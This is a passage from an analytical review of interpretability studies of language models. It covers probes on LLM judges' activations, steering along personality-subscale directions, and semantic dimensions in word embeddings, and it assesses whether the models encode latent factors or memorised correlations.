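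Rounding also affects how the probes compare with the models' own answers. A probe can predict an answer of 3.4, but the models answered in whole numbers. The probes' average slope was 1.60 before the researchers rounded the predictions, which is higher than the average of 1.01 for the models' own answers. After rounding, it was 0.71, which is lower.

Haldar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to re-express LLM judges' activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of their four criteria, they selected between 42 and 87 features that were more active for summaries experts had rated highly, or for those experts had rated poorly. Probes trained on these features usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. The gain was largest for fluency, where Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to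 0.60 for Qwen 3.5.

The judges' activations may well contain better assessments than their scores reflect. But the judges were much stricter about fluency than the experts, so a probe could match the experts' ratings much better just by learning how generous the experts were. Each criterion also had its own set of features, which fits the view that the judges tell the criteria apart, but the researchers selected those features using expert ratings that already differed between criteria, which weakens this evidence.

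### Steering and the missing causal path

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Hsu and colleagues did this with a direction for each of the 16 subscales and measured the effect on answers to all 16. They then removed any shift common to a whole row or column of the resulting table, such as when a direction raised every answer. In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the remaining effects correlated with the human correlations at 0.28 (p = 0.009).

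Part of this match may be built in, because these directions came from regressions trained on the students' real scores. Lonely students tend to be less satisfied, so the regressions for loneliness and satisfaction tend to use the same activations with opposite signs. Adding one direction would then be much like subtracting the other. A separate run with contrastive directions, which don't depend on the students' scores, gave a match of only 0.14 and could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Some of the strongest effects came from the 3B instruct models, whose contrastive directions hardly matched the human pattern.

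Hsu and colleagues describe the steering as exploratory and don't claim to have found the path from activations to role-played answers. A direction that changes answers when researchers add it may have no role in producing them normally. To test whether it does, researchers would have to intervene during the role-playing task. They could run the model on a lonely student's prompt and set its activations along the loneliness direction to the value for a sociable student, leaving its other activations unchanged. If the loneliness direction carries the relevant information, the answers about life satisfaction should change nearly as much as they would with the sociable student's prompt.

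The base models give another reason for caution. Qwen 14B Base's answers exaggerated human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, but its directions barely matched the human pattern. Either a model can produce such answers without this geometry, or the method can't find the geometry in base models. The second explanation is quite plausible because base models aren't trained to answer questions in character. If asked about weekends, a base model might write more questionnaire items, and its activations would then reveal little about the imagined person.

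Among the 14 variants, those whose directions matched human correlations more closely also had steeper slopes in their answers. The correlation between match and slope was 0.68 overall and 0.69 after adjusting for model size. It was 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models. Variants of one family share much of their design and training data, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated models would. Better training could also improve both the directions and the answers without either causing the other.

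### Three dimensions of word meaning

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), a study of single words, has clearer evidence of cause and effect. It examines a language model's input embeddings, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context. The study compares these embeddings with ratings by 1,750 Americans for 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard.

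Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that ratings like these largely reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (moving or still). For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big.

To find the kind–cruel direction, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "cruel" from that of "kind", did the same with nine other pairs of opposites, and averaged the differences. A word's score on the scale was the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations between scales matched those in people's ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

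Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with the 11% expected if the 28 scales were unrelated. The largest component was evaluation, as it is in people's ratings. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other.

The researchers then moved words along one direction and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate winter with kindness. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, they averaged about ten percentage points in the smallest model and were weaker in the larger ones.

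Part of this is arithmetic. If the directions for beauty and kindness have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word one unit towards "beautiful" also moves it 0.3 units towards "kind". The experiment also shows that the shift persists through all the model's layers and changes its answers.

In these results, a change to one dimension spreads to the others through shared directions, which is hard to reconcile with a table that has a separate entry for every pairing. But the shared structure resembles a halo effect. Winter doesn't become kinder by becoming more beautiful, and a rater that understood the two qualities would distinguish them. People's ratings of words show a similar pattern, so the models have learned something true about connotation, but this may have little to do with how the qualities themselves are related.

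### Which explanation the activations favour

The internal evidence counts most clearly against the idea that similar wording alone explains the results. In the larger instruct models, the contrastive directions resemble the human correlations in a way that item embeddings don't predict, and the prompts contained no such correlations.

It is much less clear that these directions amount to a model of latent factors. For any table of correlations among 16 dimensions, there are 16 directions whose cosines reproduce it exactly. Qwen 14B has ample room for them, with 5,120 numbers per layer for each word or fragment. The network could therefore be storing a memorised table as directions, so a match between their cosines and human correlations, like a match between two correlation matrices, doesn't rule out memorisation.

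Checking whether a few components account for most of the variation among the 16 directions, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for words, would not distinguish understanding from a copied table of human correlations. The human correlations have the same few components, so a copy would have them too.

Testing whether the directions change together when circumstances change would be more informative. Researchers could reuse the invented island, where a sedative tea makes the most distressed people sleep best, and extract directions for worry, tension, mood swings and poor sleep with and without a description of the tea in the prompt. If the model works from a factor, the description should reverse the cosines between poor sleep and the other three, in proportion to their loadings, and leave the cosines among those three unchanged. If the model's ratings of the islanders changed but the cosines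 didn't, the model would probably be using something other than these directions to produce the ratings.
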